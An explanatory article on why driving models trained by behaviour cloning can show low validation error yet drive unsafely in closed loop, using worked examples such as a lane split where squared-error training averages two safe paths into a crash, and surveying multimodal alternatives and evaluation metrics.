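# Why a regression model with low validation error can still be unsafe in closed-loop driving

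## What validation error measures and what driving requires

A regression model predicts a continuous quantity. In research on self-driving cars, this is usually a steering angle or the path the car should take over the next few seconds, and the model learns to predict it from recordings of a competent driver. Developers then test the model on recordings they kept out of the training. The validation error is the average gap between the model's predictions and what the driver did. A low validation error means that the model predicts the driver well, but not that it can drive, because when the model controls the car, its predictions affect where the car goes and therefore what the camera films next.

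The expert is the driver whose recordings supply the correct answers. This is usually a person, but *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) used a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian in a simulated town. A policy is a rule, here usually a trained model, that turns what the car observes into an action. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's recorded actions through supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers.

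### Training and scoring a steering network

The simplest version takes one camera image and outputs one steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of this kind built at NVIDIA. A data-collection car filmed the road from behind the windscreen while logging the driver's steering, and each frame with its steering command made one training example. The network computes a command for a frame, and the training procedure compares it with the driver's and slightly adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the difference. The team had about 72 hours of driving data and trained on the stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane.

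The steering command was 1/r, not the angle of the steering wheel. Here r is the radius of the car's turn in metres. The value 1/r does not depend on the car's geometry, and it passes smoothly through zero on a straight road, where the radius would be infinite. Angles are easier to picture, so the examples below use the angle of the front wheels.

A network could score well on its training frames by memorising them, so developers hold some recordings back as a validation set. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random tenth of all frames would contain near-copies of the training data. NVIDIA held out whole geographic areas to keep training material from leaking into the evaluation of its driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). This test is stricter, but it still only measures the network's predictions on recordings of someone else driving.

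Two scores are standard. Suppose the validation set has N frames, and write aᵢ for the recorded angle in frame i and âᵢ for the predicted one. Then

- mean squared error (MSE) = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²
- mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |aᵢ − âᵢ|

MSE is typically also the quantity that training minimises, as it was for the NVIDIA network. Here are three invented models on four frames of a gentle right-hand bend, with positive angles to the right:

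| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Mean absolute error | MSE (squared degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded angle | 0° | 2° | 4° | 2° | | |
| Model A | 1° | 1° | 5° | 1° | 1° | 1 |
| Model B | 0° | 2° | 4° | 0° | 0.5° | 1 |
| Model C | 1° | 3° | 5° | 3° | 1° | 1 |

Model B is perfect on three frames and misses the fourth by 2°. Its squared errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average to 1. Models A and C miss every frame by 1°, so their squared errors also average to 1, and all three models have the same MSE. B's mean absolute error is 0.5°, half that of A and C. The two metrics differ because squaring makes one 2° miss count as much as four 1° misses.

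Neither score distinguishes model A from model C, even though A's errors alternate between right and left while C's are always to the right. Squaring an error or taking its absolute value discards its sign, and averaging the errors discards their order. Sign and order affect where the car goes when the model is driving on a road, but not when it is tested on a recording.

### The closed loop

Driving is a closed loop because the model's output moves the car, which changes the model's next input. The network computes a steering angle from a camera image, and a motor turns the front wheels to that angle. The car then moves forward a little, slightly changing its position and heading, and the camera takes the next image from there.

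In the standard simplified model of a car, front wheels at angle δ send the car along an arc of curvature tan(δ)/L, where L is the distance between the axles. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this model. Suppose a car with L = 2.7 metres is travelling along a straight road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a steering error of 1° to the right. At the NVIDIA system's 30 frames per second, the car travels 67 centimetres per frame. After one frame, it is about 1.4 millimetres too far to the right and its heading is off by a quarter of a degree, which nobody in the car would notice. If the same error persists for a full second, the car is 1.3 metres too far to the right and its heading is off by more than 7°.

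Model A's errors alternate, so the car would wobble imperceptibly and stay in its lane. Model C would be a metre off course in less than 0.9 seconds if it kept making the same error. It might not, because the lane markings move in the image as the car drifts right, and a network that has learned to respond to this will steer back. Feedback can therefore correct the drift caused by a biased prediction, but it can also lead a car with small errors into places where its predictions get worse. The validation error can't be used to predict which will happen, because the recording has no images of the road from the off-course position Model C would reach.

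In offline evaluation, which the driving literature also calls open-loop evaluation, developers score a model's predictions on recorded data without letting them control the car. Each image is therefore the same whatever the model predicted from the one before. A network could output "hard left" on a straight motorway, and the next frame would still show the view from the middle of the lane, because the expert's car was there. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck* that this method takes few resources and needs no simulator, but never exposes the model to the consequences of its own actions.

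A closed-loop test consists of rollouts, runs in which the policy drives for many steps. The number of steps is the rollout's horizon. A ten-minute rollout at 30 decisions per second has a horizon of 18,000 steps, and every image after the first depends on the policy's earlier decisions.

Recordings can also be used for a rough closed-loop test if the images are altered to follow the simulated car's position. Bojarski and his colleagues at NVIDIA ran such a test before trying their network on a road. Their simulator gave the network the first frame of a recorded drive and used a mathematical model of the car's motion to calculate where the network's command would take the car. It then warped the next recorded frame to approximate the view from that position, and repeated the process for each later frame. When the simulated car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted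 a human intervention and put the car back. The team counted each intervention as six seconds and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy", so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%.

### From ALVINN to path planners

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to steer from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, taking a coarse camera image and a laser range image as input. Each of its 45 output units stood for one curvature, from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle followed the most active one, so it was not strictly a regression model with a single output. On simulated images it had not seen before, the network came within two units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. It also steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second.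 The first result came from artificial images and the second from one path in good weather, so neither supports much of a claim about roads in general, and neither can be calculated from the other.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau trained a neural network on about five minutes of human driving. It could then drive a van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. He saw that a driver who stays in the middle of the road provides no examples of getting back there, so he added shifted and rotated copies of each image to make up for the missing examples.

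The NVIDIA network of 2016 revived the approach with far more data and computing power, and with a similar remedy for the missing examples. The team judged the network by how it drove. On a typical trip from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. This was impressive for a network that had learned from steering commands alone, but it was not yet safe driving without a supervisor. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, 98% means one takeover every five minutes.

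NVIDIA then stopped having its network output steering commands. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a steering angle does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. A single angle also does not show where the car is heading next, and is hard to combine with an obstacle-detection system. The later network, PilotNet, therefore outputs a path, and an independent controller steers the car along it.

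*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that paths have become the dominant output of learned driving systems. A recent example is the planner in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It predicts eight positions and headings of the car over the next four seconds. Ten times a second, another layer of software keeps the shape of that path, calculates a suitable speed along it, and sends the result to a controller. When the team sent the raw plan straight to the controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. The plan required the car to slow down faster than its brakes allowed, and the controller tried to meet the plan's targets by steering.

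The usual offline score for a predicted path is displacement error, its distance from the recorded path. Researchers either average this distance over the predicted points or take it at the end point. If a prediction lies 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres from the recorded path at four successive points, the average displacement error is 0.4 metres and the final one is 0.9 metres. An error in metres is easier to compare with the width of a lane than one in degrees, but the recorded car still goes where the expert drove it, whatever the model predicts. Hu and colleagues warn that a path with a small displacement error can still stall the car, steer it into conflict with other traffic or make it brake abruptly.

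### From low error to safe driving

Anyone who picks a model for the road by its validation error relies on some version of the assumption that a model with low validation error will drive safely, though few researchers would state it so bluntly. Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers usually evaluated networks of this kind by their average prediction error on a large set of expert driving. Most research groups cannot afford to test a fleet of cars on real roads instead.

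Nor is the inference silly. A network that has learned nothing about roads will have a large error and will leave the road at the first bend. At the other extreme, a policy that matched a safe expert exactly, in every situation it could ever meet, would be as safe as the expert. Real models fall in between. Their error is low but not zero, developers measure it on a finite set of recordings, and what they report is an average. To get from there to safe driving one has to assume five things:

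1. The average reflects every situation that matters for safety, however few frames it fills.
2. The action the expert took is the only good one, so that the model never faces, say, a lane split where left and right are both fine and the middle is not.
3. The inputs in the validation set resemble what the car will see when the model drives it, even after the model's own small errors have begun to add up.
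4. The cues that the model uses to predict the expert's action still indicate the right action once the model is in control.
5. The distance between the predicted action and the recorded one measures the harm that the prediction would do.

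## How squared error turns two safe choices into an unsafe one

The assumption that the expert's action is the only good one is reasonable on an empty bend, but it fails where a lane divides around a traffic island and some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. Researchers call such a situation multimodal because it has two or more distinct good actions (its modes) with bad ones in between. A regression model still outputs a single number, and training on squared error pulls that number towards the average of what the drivers did, which would steer the car into the island.

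### Why the average has the lowest squared error

Suppose many expert drivers receive the same input, a camera image of the road ahead, and choose somewhat different steering angles a. The conditional mean m is the average of those angles, and E[ ] denotes an average over the drivers. If the model predicts â for this image, its expected squared error is E[(a − â)²].

To find the â that makes this smallest, write a − â as (a − m) + (m − â) and multiply out the square:

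E[(a − â)²] = E[(a − m)²] + 2(m − â) · E[a − m] + (m − â)²

The middle term is zero, because the drivers' deviations from their own average cancel out. That leaves

expected squared error = variance of the experts' angles + (m − â)²

The variance measures the spread of the experts' actions and doesn't depend on the prediction. The other term is the squared distance between the prediction and the conditional mean, which is zero only when â = m. The conditional mean therefore minimizes the expected squared error, even if no expert has ever steered at that angle.

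Across a whole dataset, the MSE is likewise the average spread of the experts' actions plus the average squared distance between the model and the conditional mean, and a validation score gives only the sum. An MSE of 0.001 could come from a perfect fit to the mean on roads where drivers differ, or from a mediocre fit on roads where they all do the same thing. Changing the model cannot remove the spread unless the model also gets extra input that explains why the drivers differed.

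Squared error also follows from an assumption about probability. Suppose the expert's angle comes from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the model's prediction f(x) and with the same variance σ² for every input x. The negative logarithm of the probability density of a recorded angle a is then

−log p(a | x) = (a − f(x))² / (2σ²) + constant

Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the network weights that make the recorded actions most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of these terms. With σ fixed, this is the same as minimising MSE. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) uses this link to explain the problem with training on MSE, which in effect assumes that experts' actions scatter around one value in a bell curve of constant width. If the actions cluster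 around two values, a bigger network does not help, because the assumed curve still has only one peak.

They also fitted a network to artificial data in which each output was either x³ + 50 or x³ − 50, with equal probability, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Trained on squared error, the network learned to predict roughly x³, which is almost 17 standard deviations from either group of outputs. The variance at any input is 3² + 50² = 2,509. In a version with 50 training points, the network's test MSE was 2,564, so nearly all of its error came from variance in the outputs that no model could have removed.

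### A lane split in numbers

Suppose a slow road divides around an island. Half of the drivers steer at −0.2 radians (about 11° to the left) and half at +0.2, and nothing in the image shows which way a driver means to go. After 8 metres of travel, these angles put a car with 2.7 metres between its axles about 2.3 metres to the left or right of its original line, with the island between the two positions.

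A model that predicts 0 is wrong by 0.2 whichever way the driver went, so its expected squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. A model that always goes left matches half of the drivers exactly and misses the other half by 0.4, which gives (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.08. The second model never hits the island, but its error is twice that of the first, which hits it every time, so a developer who selects the model with the lower MSE will choose the one that crashes. A competent human driver who chose sides independently would also get 0.08 when scored against the first driver's recordings.

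Mean absolute error behaves differently, as the table shows for an even split and for one where 60% of drivers go left.

| Predicted angle | Result | Squared error, 50/50 | Squared error, 60/40 | Absolute error, 50/50 | Absolute error, 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | passes on the left | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| −0.04 | hits the island | 0.0416 | 0.0384 | 0.2 | 0.192 |
| 0 | hits the island | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
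| +0.2 | passes on the right | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

With a 50/50 split, every angle from −0.2 to +0.2 has the same absolute error, because moving the prediction towards one group of drivers moves it away from the other by the same amount. The score is therefore the same whether the car passes the island or hits it. With a 60/40 split, the lowest absolute error is at −0.2, because absolute error is smallest at the median, and the median driver goes left. This is an advantage over squared error, whose minimum only shifts to −0.04, which puts the car about half a metre from the middle of the island after 8 metres. But absolute error can still rank an unsafe model above a safe one. A model that always passes on the right is as safe as one that always passes on the left, but its error is 0.24, while a model that steers straight into the island has an error of 0.2.

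This matters less as more drivers choose the same side. If 90% go left, the conditional mean is −0.16, and the car ends up 1.9 metres to the left instead of 2.3. Whether it clears the island depends on the island's width.

### Twenty frames in 200,000

A squared error of 0.04 would stand out if someone checked that frame, but it barely changes the average over a large validation set. Suppose the set has 200,000 frames, about 5.6 hours at ten frames a second, and 20 of them show a split. Their squared errors sum to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, which adds 0.8 / 200,000 = 0.000004 to the MSE.

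Cervera and colleagues also trained a network to predict steering from front-camera recordings that the online school Udacity had published for a competition. Its test MSE averaged 0.00079 over ten repetitions, with a standard error of 0.00004, which implies that single repetitions typically differed from the average by about 0.00013. The splits would add about 0.5% to the MSE, or about 0.000004. Retraining the same network could therefore change the MSE about thirty times as much as all the splits would. Repairing the fault, so that the car reliably turns left instead of crashing, would raise the MSE by another 0.000004.

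One remedy is to label the frames by type of situation and report the error for each type, as with turns and straight roads. The error for lane splits would then be 0.04, about fifty times the overall average, which would presumably prompt someone to investigate. They would still have to examine the predictions, since the safe model that always goes left would have a higher error there, 0.08. A high error for one type of situation may mean that the model handles it badly, or only that good drivers disagree about what to do. The breakdown also covers only the types of situation that developers thought to label.

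Twenty frames are also less evidence than they appear. They might come from two one-second approaches to an island. A driver who has decided to go left steers left in all ten frames of the approach, on the same road and in the same light, so the 20 frames amount to two observations of what drivers do at splits. There is an even chance that both drivers took the same side. If both went left, a model that always goes left has an error of 0, the model that crashes has an error of 0.04, and the equally safe model that always goes right has an error of 0.16.

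A successful test also shows less when it has few independent cases. If a model gets past two independently chosen splits, its failure rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. After twenty independent successes, the limit falls to 14%. Twenty frames from two approaches count as only two cases, so the 78% limit applies. Cervera and colleagues point out that the usual derivation of the training loss assumes independent examples, and that their own steering data violate this assumption because the data come from a short stretch of human driving.

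### Would an uncertain model give a warning?

An obvious repair is to let the network output the width of the bell curve as well as its centre. The loss for one frame, leaving out a constant, then becomes

log σ(x) + (a − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²)

The logarithm penalises wide curves, and the fraction penalises misses more heavily when the curve is narrow. The best-fitting curve has the same mean and variance as the experts' actions, so at the lane split it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians. Its most probable angle points the car straight at the island, and the density there is about 1.6 times the density at either angle the drivers used. The extra output improved the fit to the Udacity recordings considerably, but Cervera and colleagues conclude that at a split the car "would still crash".

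A supervising program could treat a large σ as a warning and slow the car down. However, a mean and a variance don't determine the shape of a distribution. If drivers on an open yard steered at every angle between −0.35 and +0.35 equally often, the mean would again be 0 and the variance almost exactly 0.04. The network's output would be nearly the same in both places, even though driving straight ahead would be safe in the yard.

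Bayesian neural networks address another kind of uncertainty, about whether the training data were sufficient to determine the weights. They use a probability distribution over sets of weights instead of a single set. Where the data are thin, networks drawn from this distribution give different predictions, which warns of the uncertainty. At a well-recorded split, their predictions are similar. The uncertainty about the mean is roughly 0.2/√n after n independent approaches, so 0.02 radians after 100 and 0.002 after 10,000. More recordings of the island therefore reduce the estimated uncertainty about a mean that steers the car into it. In the artificial problem with two answers, Cervera and colleagues found that this uncertainty had vanished throughout the range covered by the training data. The remaining uncertainty was whether a single bell curve was the right kind of model, which the Bayesian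 calculation assumes.

No car crashed in this work. The lane split in the paper is an illustration, and the steering experiment scored predictions on recordings. In a later essay, *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash*, co-author Henning (2025) complains that academic caution had obscured the message and argues more bluntly that a model with near-zero MSE can still fail dramatically. The derivation above supports him on what squared error rewards. How often a real car would crash this way is an empirical question, and the essay has no data on it. Henning accepts that navigation, lane detection and planning make such a crash less likely, but in his view they don't remove the cause.

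Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained two networks based on NVIDIA's PilotNet and tested them in a driving simulator. The regression network crashed twice per lap on average, while a network that chose among 200 narrow ranges of steering angle crashed zero to one times. Averaging between good actions could explain the difference, but so could other effects of changing the output and the loss. The researchers did not trace the crashes to ambiguous places on the track.

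Their test of whether uncertainty can warn of unsafe predictions is more informative. They labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road. They estimated the regression network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off, which approximates a Bayesian network. When they paired unsafe predictions with safe ones, the unsafe prediction had the higher uncertainty in 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The best measure for the other network reached 77%, but neither measure is reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

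The clearest measured failures from averaging come from robots. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes around obstacles. The regression policy predicted an invalid average route in all four and never succeeded. On a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways, the regression policy averaged the two grasps and also never succeeded. Another model committed to one grasp and succeeded in 85% of attempts, even though it had not learned the other.

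The navigation tasks were harder than driving in one respect, because the policy had to produce all 60 steps of its route from a single image taken at the start. A car gets new images many times a second. Once it is slightly left of centre, most of the drivers recorded from that position may have been on their way left, so the conditional mean shifts left and the car follows. This feedback could move the car to one side before it reaches the island, but it could also act too late.

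### When the average is a good action

The argument against squared error applies only when the actions between the good ones are bad. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members, so if the safe actions form a convex set, their average is also safe. For example, if two drivers take a bend 20 centimetres apart, a car halfway between them is also in the lane. *VADv2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a driving model that assigns probabilities to many possible actions, identifies the danger as arising when the set is not convex and regression may produce an in-between action.

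A speed between two safe ones is often harmless too. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) studied TransFuser, a model that predicts waypoints, the car's future positions at fixed time intervals. The distance between waypoints determines the speed. The expert, a program driving in the CARLA simulator, always aimed for 0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h, but TransFuser's predictions covered the whole range. It slowed down at a green light that might have turned red, and when a cyclist cut into its path, it was already going slowly enough to stop in time.

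To test whether the in-between speeds helped, Jaeger and colleagues built a version that predicted the path separately and assigned a probability to each of the four speeds. They tried two ways of turning these probabilities into a command.

| Output | Collisions with vehicles per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.70 | 49 |
| Path and most likely speed | 1.25 | 40 |
| Path and probability-weighted average speed | 0.83 | 50 |

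The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and violations. With the most likely speed, the car always did something the expert might have done, but it hit other vehicles one and a half times as often as with the average. Averaging is therefore not always the more dangerous choice. If "go" means 29 km/h and "stop" means 0, an even mixture gives 14.5 km/h, where the braking distance is about a quarter of what it is at 29 km/h.

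TransFuser evidently did not pick one of the four speeds, though the table for the lane split might lead one to expect it to, since waypoint models typically train on absolute error. One possible reason is that absolute error hardly changes between the options when the split is close to 50/50, so training only weakly favors any one of them.

The result should not be generalised to all decisions about speed. Suppose a car at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) is 25 metres from the stop line when the light turns amber. Half of the drivers brake at 4 metres per second squared and stop just before the line, and the other half continue at the same speed and clear the junction. The average is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. A car braking at that rate would take 49 metres to stop, ending up 24 metres past the line, among the crossing traffic. Jaeger and colleagues tested only driving below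 35 km/h, on lanes without stationary obstacles, so they did not test averaging two ways around an obstacle either.

The derivation shows that the average is the best possible prediction under squared error, but a trained network may not reach it. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network may instead settle on one of the modes. They trained policies on 34 routes through a simulated town without showing them the planned route, so similar views of a junction were paired with different turns. The squared-error policy covered an average of 125 of the simulator's distance units before an infraction or the time limit ended the run, while a policy that draws its actions at random from a learned distribution covered 52. In a second town that neither policy had trained on, the order reversed: the squared-error policy covered 71 and the other covered 166. These mixed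 results, from tests without traffic, do not show that regression always fails at junctions or that abandoning it is always an improvement.

Results from robot arms are even less favourable to the argument. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with policies that generate a distribution of actions, using the same network designs for both on 28 common benchmarks. The two approaches performed about equally well on most tasks. The team then replaced the random actions of one generating policy with the average of 64 of them, which should cause many failures if the actions fall into separate groups. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on a task where the robot pushes a block, and from 80% to 76% on a harder task of hanging up a tool. Datres and colleagues explain such results by the lack of distinct options to average. In the standard simulated benchmarks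 they examined, experts had on average between 1.0 and about 1.2 per situation.

Rare multimodal situations still matter, because a car that drives into every island it meets is unacceptable even if it meets few of them. Rare cases barely change the average number of options, just as they barely change the average error. In the imagined validation set with 20 frames of lane splits, drivers have an average of 1.0001 options per frame.

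### What a navigation command settles

In the lane split, the drivers differed because they had different destinations. A network given the destination should not have to average over drivers going different ways. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) gave their network a command along with each image: follow the road, turn left, go straight or turn right at the next junction. The conditional mean is then the average over drivers who had the same command. At the island, every driver with the "left" command steers −0.2 radians, so the mean is also −0.2 and the lowest possible squared error falls from 0.04 to zero.

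In the simulated town where the training data came from, the best network with commands reached its destination on 88% of trips. A network without commands managed only 20%, because it had not been told where to go. Surprisingly, the network without commands drove 5.8 kilometres between infractions in that town, while the one with commands drove only 2.3. Both had trained on squared error, so ambiguous junctions had evidently not made the network without commands crash at every turn. The team suggests that it was free to take the easier way at each junction. In a second town, the network without commands did worse, driving 0.9 kilometres between infractions compared with 1.2 for the one with commands.

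A route command still leaves other choices open. Suppose a large box has fallen into the middle of a wide lane. Drivers all have the same command to follow the road, but some pass the box on the left and others on the right. As with the traffic island, a model trained with squared error averages these paths and can steer into the box. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) describes the same problem for drones flying between trees, where the average of several likely paths can itself be very unlikely. The paper's network therefore predicts several paths at once.

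The safe choices can also differ in timing. Guan and colleagues describe a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, where a driver may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues from the other cars. The command "turn left" applies to all three. If half of the drivers wait behind the line and half complete the turn, their average position a few seconds later is in the oncoming lane. A finer command, such as "wait" or "pass the box on the left", would remove this ambiguity too, but another part of the system would first have to detect the oncoming car or the box and decide what to do.

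## Models that represent several possible actions

A navigation command does not specify which side of a fallen box to pass on, so the model itself has to represent "left" and "right" as separate options. It can do this by outputting a probability distribution over actions, or a set of candidate paths, instead of a single number. The car can take only one action at a time, so the model also needs a rule for choosing one, and a bad rule undoes the benefit of representing the options separately.

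### Bins, path sets and mixtures

The simplest method turns regression into classification. The developer divides the range of steering angles into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. Training minimises the cross-entropy −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of the bin that contains the driver's angle. At the traffic island, the average loss is lowest when the network gives half of the probability to the bin at −0.2 radians, half to the bin at +0.2 and none to the bins in between. The car then uses the steering angle at the centre of the most probable bin. One drawback is that the loss is the same whether misplaced probability is in the bin next to the correct one or at the far end of the range.

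Planners that output paths can use a fixed set of typical paths instead of bins, and choose the one with the highest probability or score. The car can never take a path outside the set. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that developers have responded with increasingly large sets, which slow the planner down and often cause its scorer to overfit to those paths.

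The output can also stay continuous. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, used a network to set the parameters of several bell curves at once. For a steering angle a, an input x and m curves, the probability density is

p(a | x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · 1/(σᵢ(x)√(2π)) · exp(−(a − μᵢ(x))² / (2σᵢ(x)²))

Here μᵢ is the centre of curve i, σᵢ is its width, and αᵢ is its weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the network outputs 3m numbers. The loss for a recorded angle is −ln p(a | x). With m = 1 and a fixed width, this is ordinary squared error. With m = 2, one curve can fit the drivers who went left and the other those who went right, because the loss for a recorded angle can be low when only one curve is near it.

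Bishop tested this on artificial data where the same input could have up to three different outputs. A least-squares network averaged the outputs and fitted the data badly. The centre of the most probable of three curves always lay close to real data, but it jumped from one group of outputs to another as the input changed. In a car, a slight change in the image can therefore switch the plan from left to right.

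An energy-based model takes the action as an input alongside the image. It outputs one number, the energy E(x, a), which is low when the action suits the image. To steer, the software computes the energy of many candidate angles and picks the lowest. Training converts the energies of the candidates aⱼ into probabilities,

p(a | x) = exp(−E(x, a)) / Σⱼ exp(−E(x, aⱼ))

and maximises the probability of the driver's angle. At the island, the energy would have one valley on the left, another on the right and a ridge between them.

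### Actions made from noise

A normalizing flow starts from a random number z, drawn from a standard bell curve, and computes the action as a = g(z; x). The function g is invertible and its shape depends on the image. This gives an exact density,

log p(a | x) = log p(z) − log |∂g/∂z|

so developers can train the network by maximum likelihood. If g is very steep around z = 0, few random numbers lead to an angle between the two groups of drivers. Cervera and colleagues fitted a flow to their artificial data with two answers, and it captured both. They warn that flows need more memory and computing time, arguably need more data, and learn a second mode only if the training data contain enough examples of it.

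Diffusion policies also start from noise, but remove it in small steps. Pan and colleagues studied a close relative called flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action a with noise z to get

I = t·a + (1 − t)·z

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). A network b learns the direction from noise to action by minimising E‖b(I, t, x) − (a − z)‖². When the policy acts, it draws a random z and follows the predicted direction, in nine steps in their experiments.

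Squared error works here because the network still learns an average, but only over recordings that fit the partly formed action. In units of 0.2 radians, steering left is −1 and steering right is +1. A partly formed action of +0.25 is pure noise at t = 0, so the chance that the recorded driver went right is 50%. For the same value, the chance is 73% at t = 0.5 and 99.8% at t = 0.75. The average therefore shifts to the right as the action takes shape. In the same way, noise that starts on the negative side ends on the left.

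### How the mean brings the fault back

For a mixture, the mean of the predicted distribution is Σ αᵢμᵢ, which Bishop showed to be the same function that a least-squares network learns. At the island, this mean is 0, so a car that steers at it crashes. The car also crashes if it steers at a probability-weighted average of steering bins or an average of many diffusion samples. Starting the flow-matching policy from z = 0 to make it deterministic causes the same failure when the split is exactly even, because left and right cancel at every step.

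Bishop suggests two better rules for a mixture: take the centre of the curve with the largest weight αᵢ, or the centre of the curve with the highest peak, which is roughly the one with the largest αᵢ/σᵢ. For example, if the left curve has weight 0.6 and width 0.06 and the right one has weight 0.4 and width 0.02, the car goes left under the weight rule but right under the peak rule (0.4/0.02 = 20 against 0.6/0.06 = 10). Either is fine at the island, but Bishop notes that the weight rule is less affected when scarce data make a curve too narrow.

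### Scoring a model with several answers

Developers usually score a predicted distribution by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p(a | x) over the validation recordings. A lower score is better, and it can be negative because a density can exceed 1. Suppose drivers' actions at the island scatter around −0.2 and +0.2 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians in each group.

| Predicted distribution | Rule for choosing | Negative log-likelihood | Result |
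|---|---|---|---|
| One wide curve centred on 0 | centre | −0.19 | hits the island |
| Two narrow curves at −0.2 and +0.2 | centre of one curve | −1.80 | passes |
| Two narrow curves at −0.2 and +0.2 | mean | −1.80 | hits the island |
| One narrow curve at −0.2 | centre | 97.5 | passes on the left |

The two-curve model scores better than the wide one, as it should, because its spread is closer to that of the drivers. But the score doesn't depend on the rule for choosing an action, so it is the same whether the two-curve car passes the island or hits it. A model that always goes left is safe, but it scores very badly because it gives almost no probability to going right, as some drivers did.

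For planners that output K candidate paths, a common score is best-of-K displacement error, which counts only the candidate closest to the recorded path. Suppose the recorded driver passed the island on the left. Planner P proposes three paths and planner Q only one:

| | Probability | Displacement error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, left path | 0.25 | 0.2 m | passes |
| P, middle path | 0.45 | 1.2 m | hits the island |
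| P, right path | 0.30 | 2.3 m | passes |
| Q, left path | 1 | 0.5 m | passes |

P's best-of-3 error is 0.2 metres, lower than Q's 0.5, but P follows its most probable path, which leads into the island. Adding more candidates can never make a best-of-K score worse, even if they are random. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the selected path as well as the best one.

The gap is large in practice. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 133 candidate paths. The closest candidate was on average 0.33 metres from the expert's path over six seconds, but two of the trained selectors picked it only about 12% of the time. The 12% figure overstates the problem, since the next-closest of 133 paths may be almost as good. The 0.33 metres makes the model look more accurate than it is, because five of the candidates were altered copies of the expert's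 own path.

In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in driving quality between the best of the 64 paths their planner proposes and the one a trained scorer picks. They used the NAVSIM benchmark's 0–100 score. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that this score is based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort in a four-second simulation where other traffic does not react. The best path scored 99.75 on average and the chosen path 94.76. In about 226 of the 12,146 scenes (1.86%), the chosen path scored zero. In another comparison, better training targets raised the best path's score by 2.8 points but the chosen path's by only 1.5.

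*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* argues that the set of candidates often limits these planners more than the scorer does, because ideal selection from existing sets can already beat a human driver. But that seems to suggest that the scorer is the greater limit. In Rao's test, the best candidate path scored 99.75, so better candidates could add at most a quarter of a point, while better selection could add five. *DriveTTO* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a good plan may be missing from the set but that a scorer can also overlook one that is there.

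### Switching between left and right

A model that represents the modes separately can still hit the island if it chooses between them again at every step. Suppose the car approaches at 5 metres per second and the model makes ten decisions a second. If the probabilities are close to 50/50, small changes in the image can change which side it chooses. If it alternates between −0.2 and +0.2 radians, the car will be only about 15 centimetres from its original line after 8 metres, compared with 2.3 metres if it had kept to one side. Scoring the frames separately offline would not reveal this fault, because each decision is acceptable on its own. An early move to one side may change the later images enough to make the model keep choosing that side before it reaches the island, as may also happen with a regression model.

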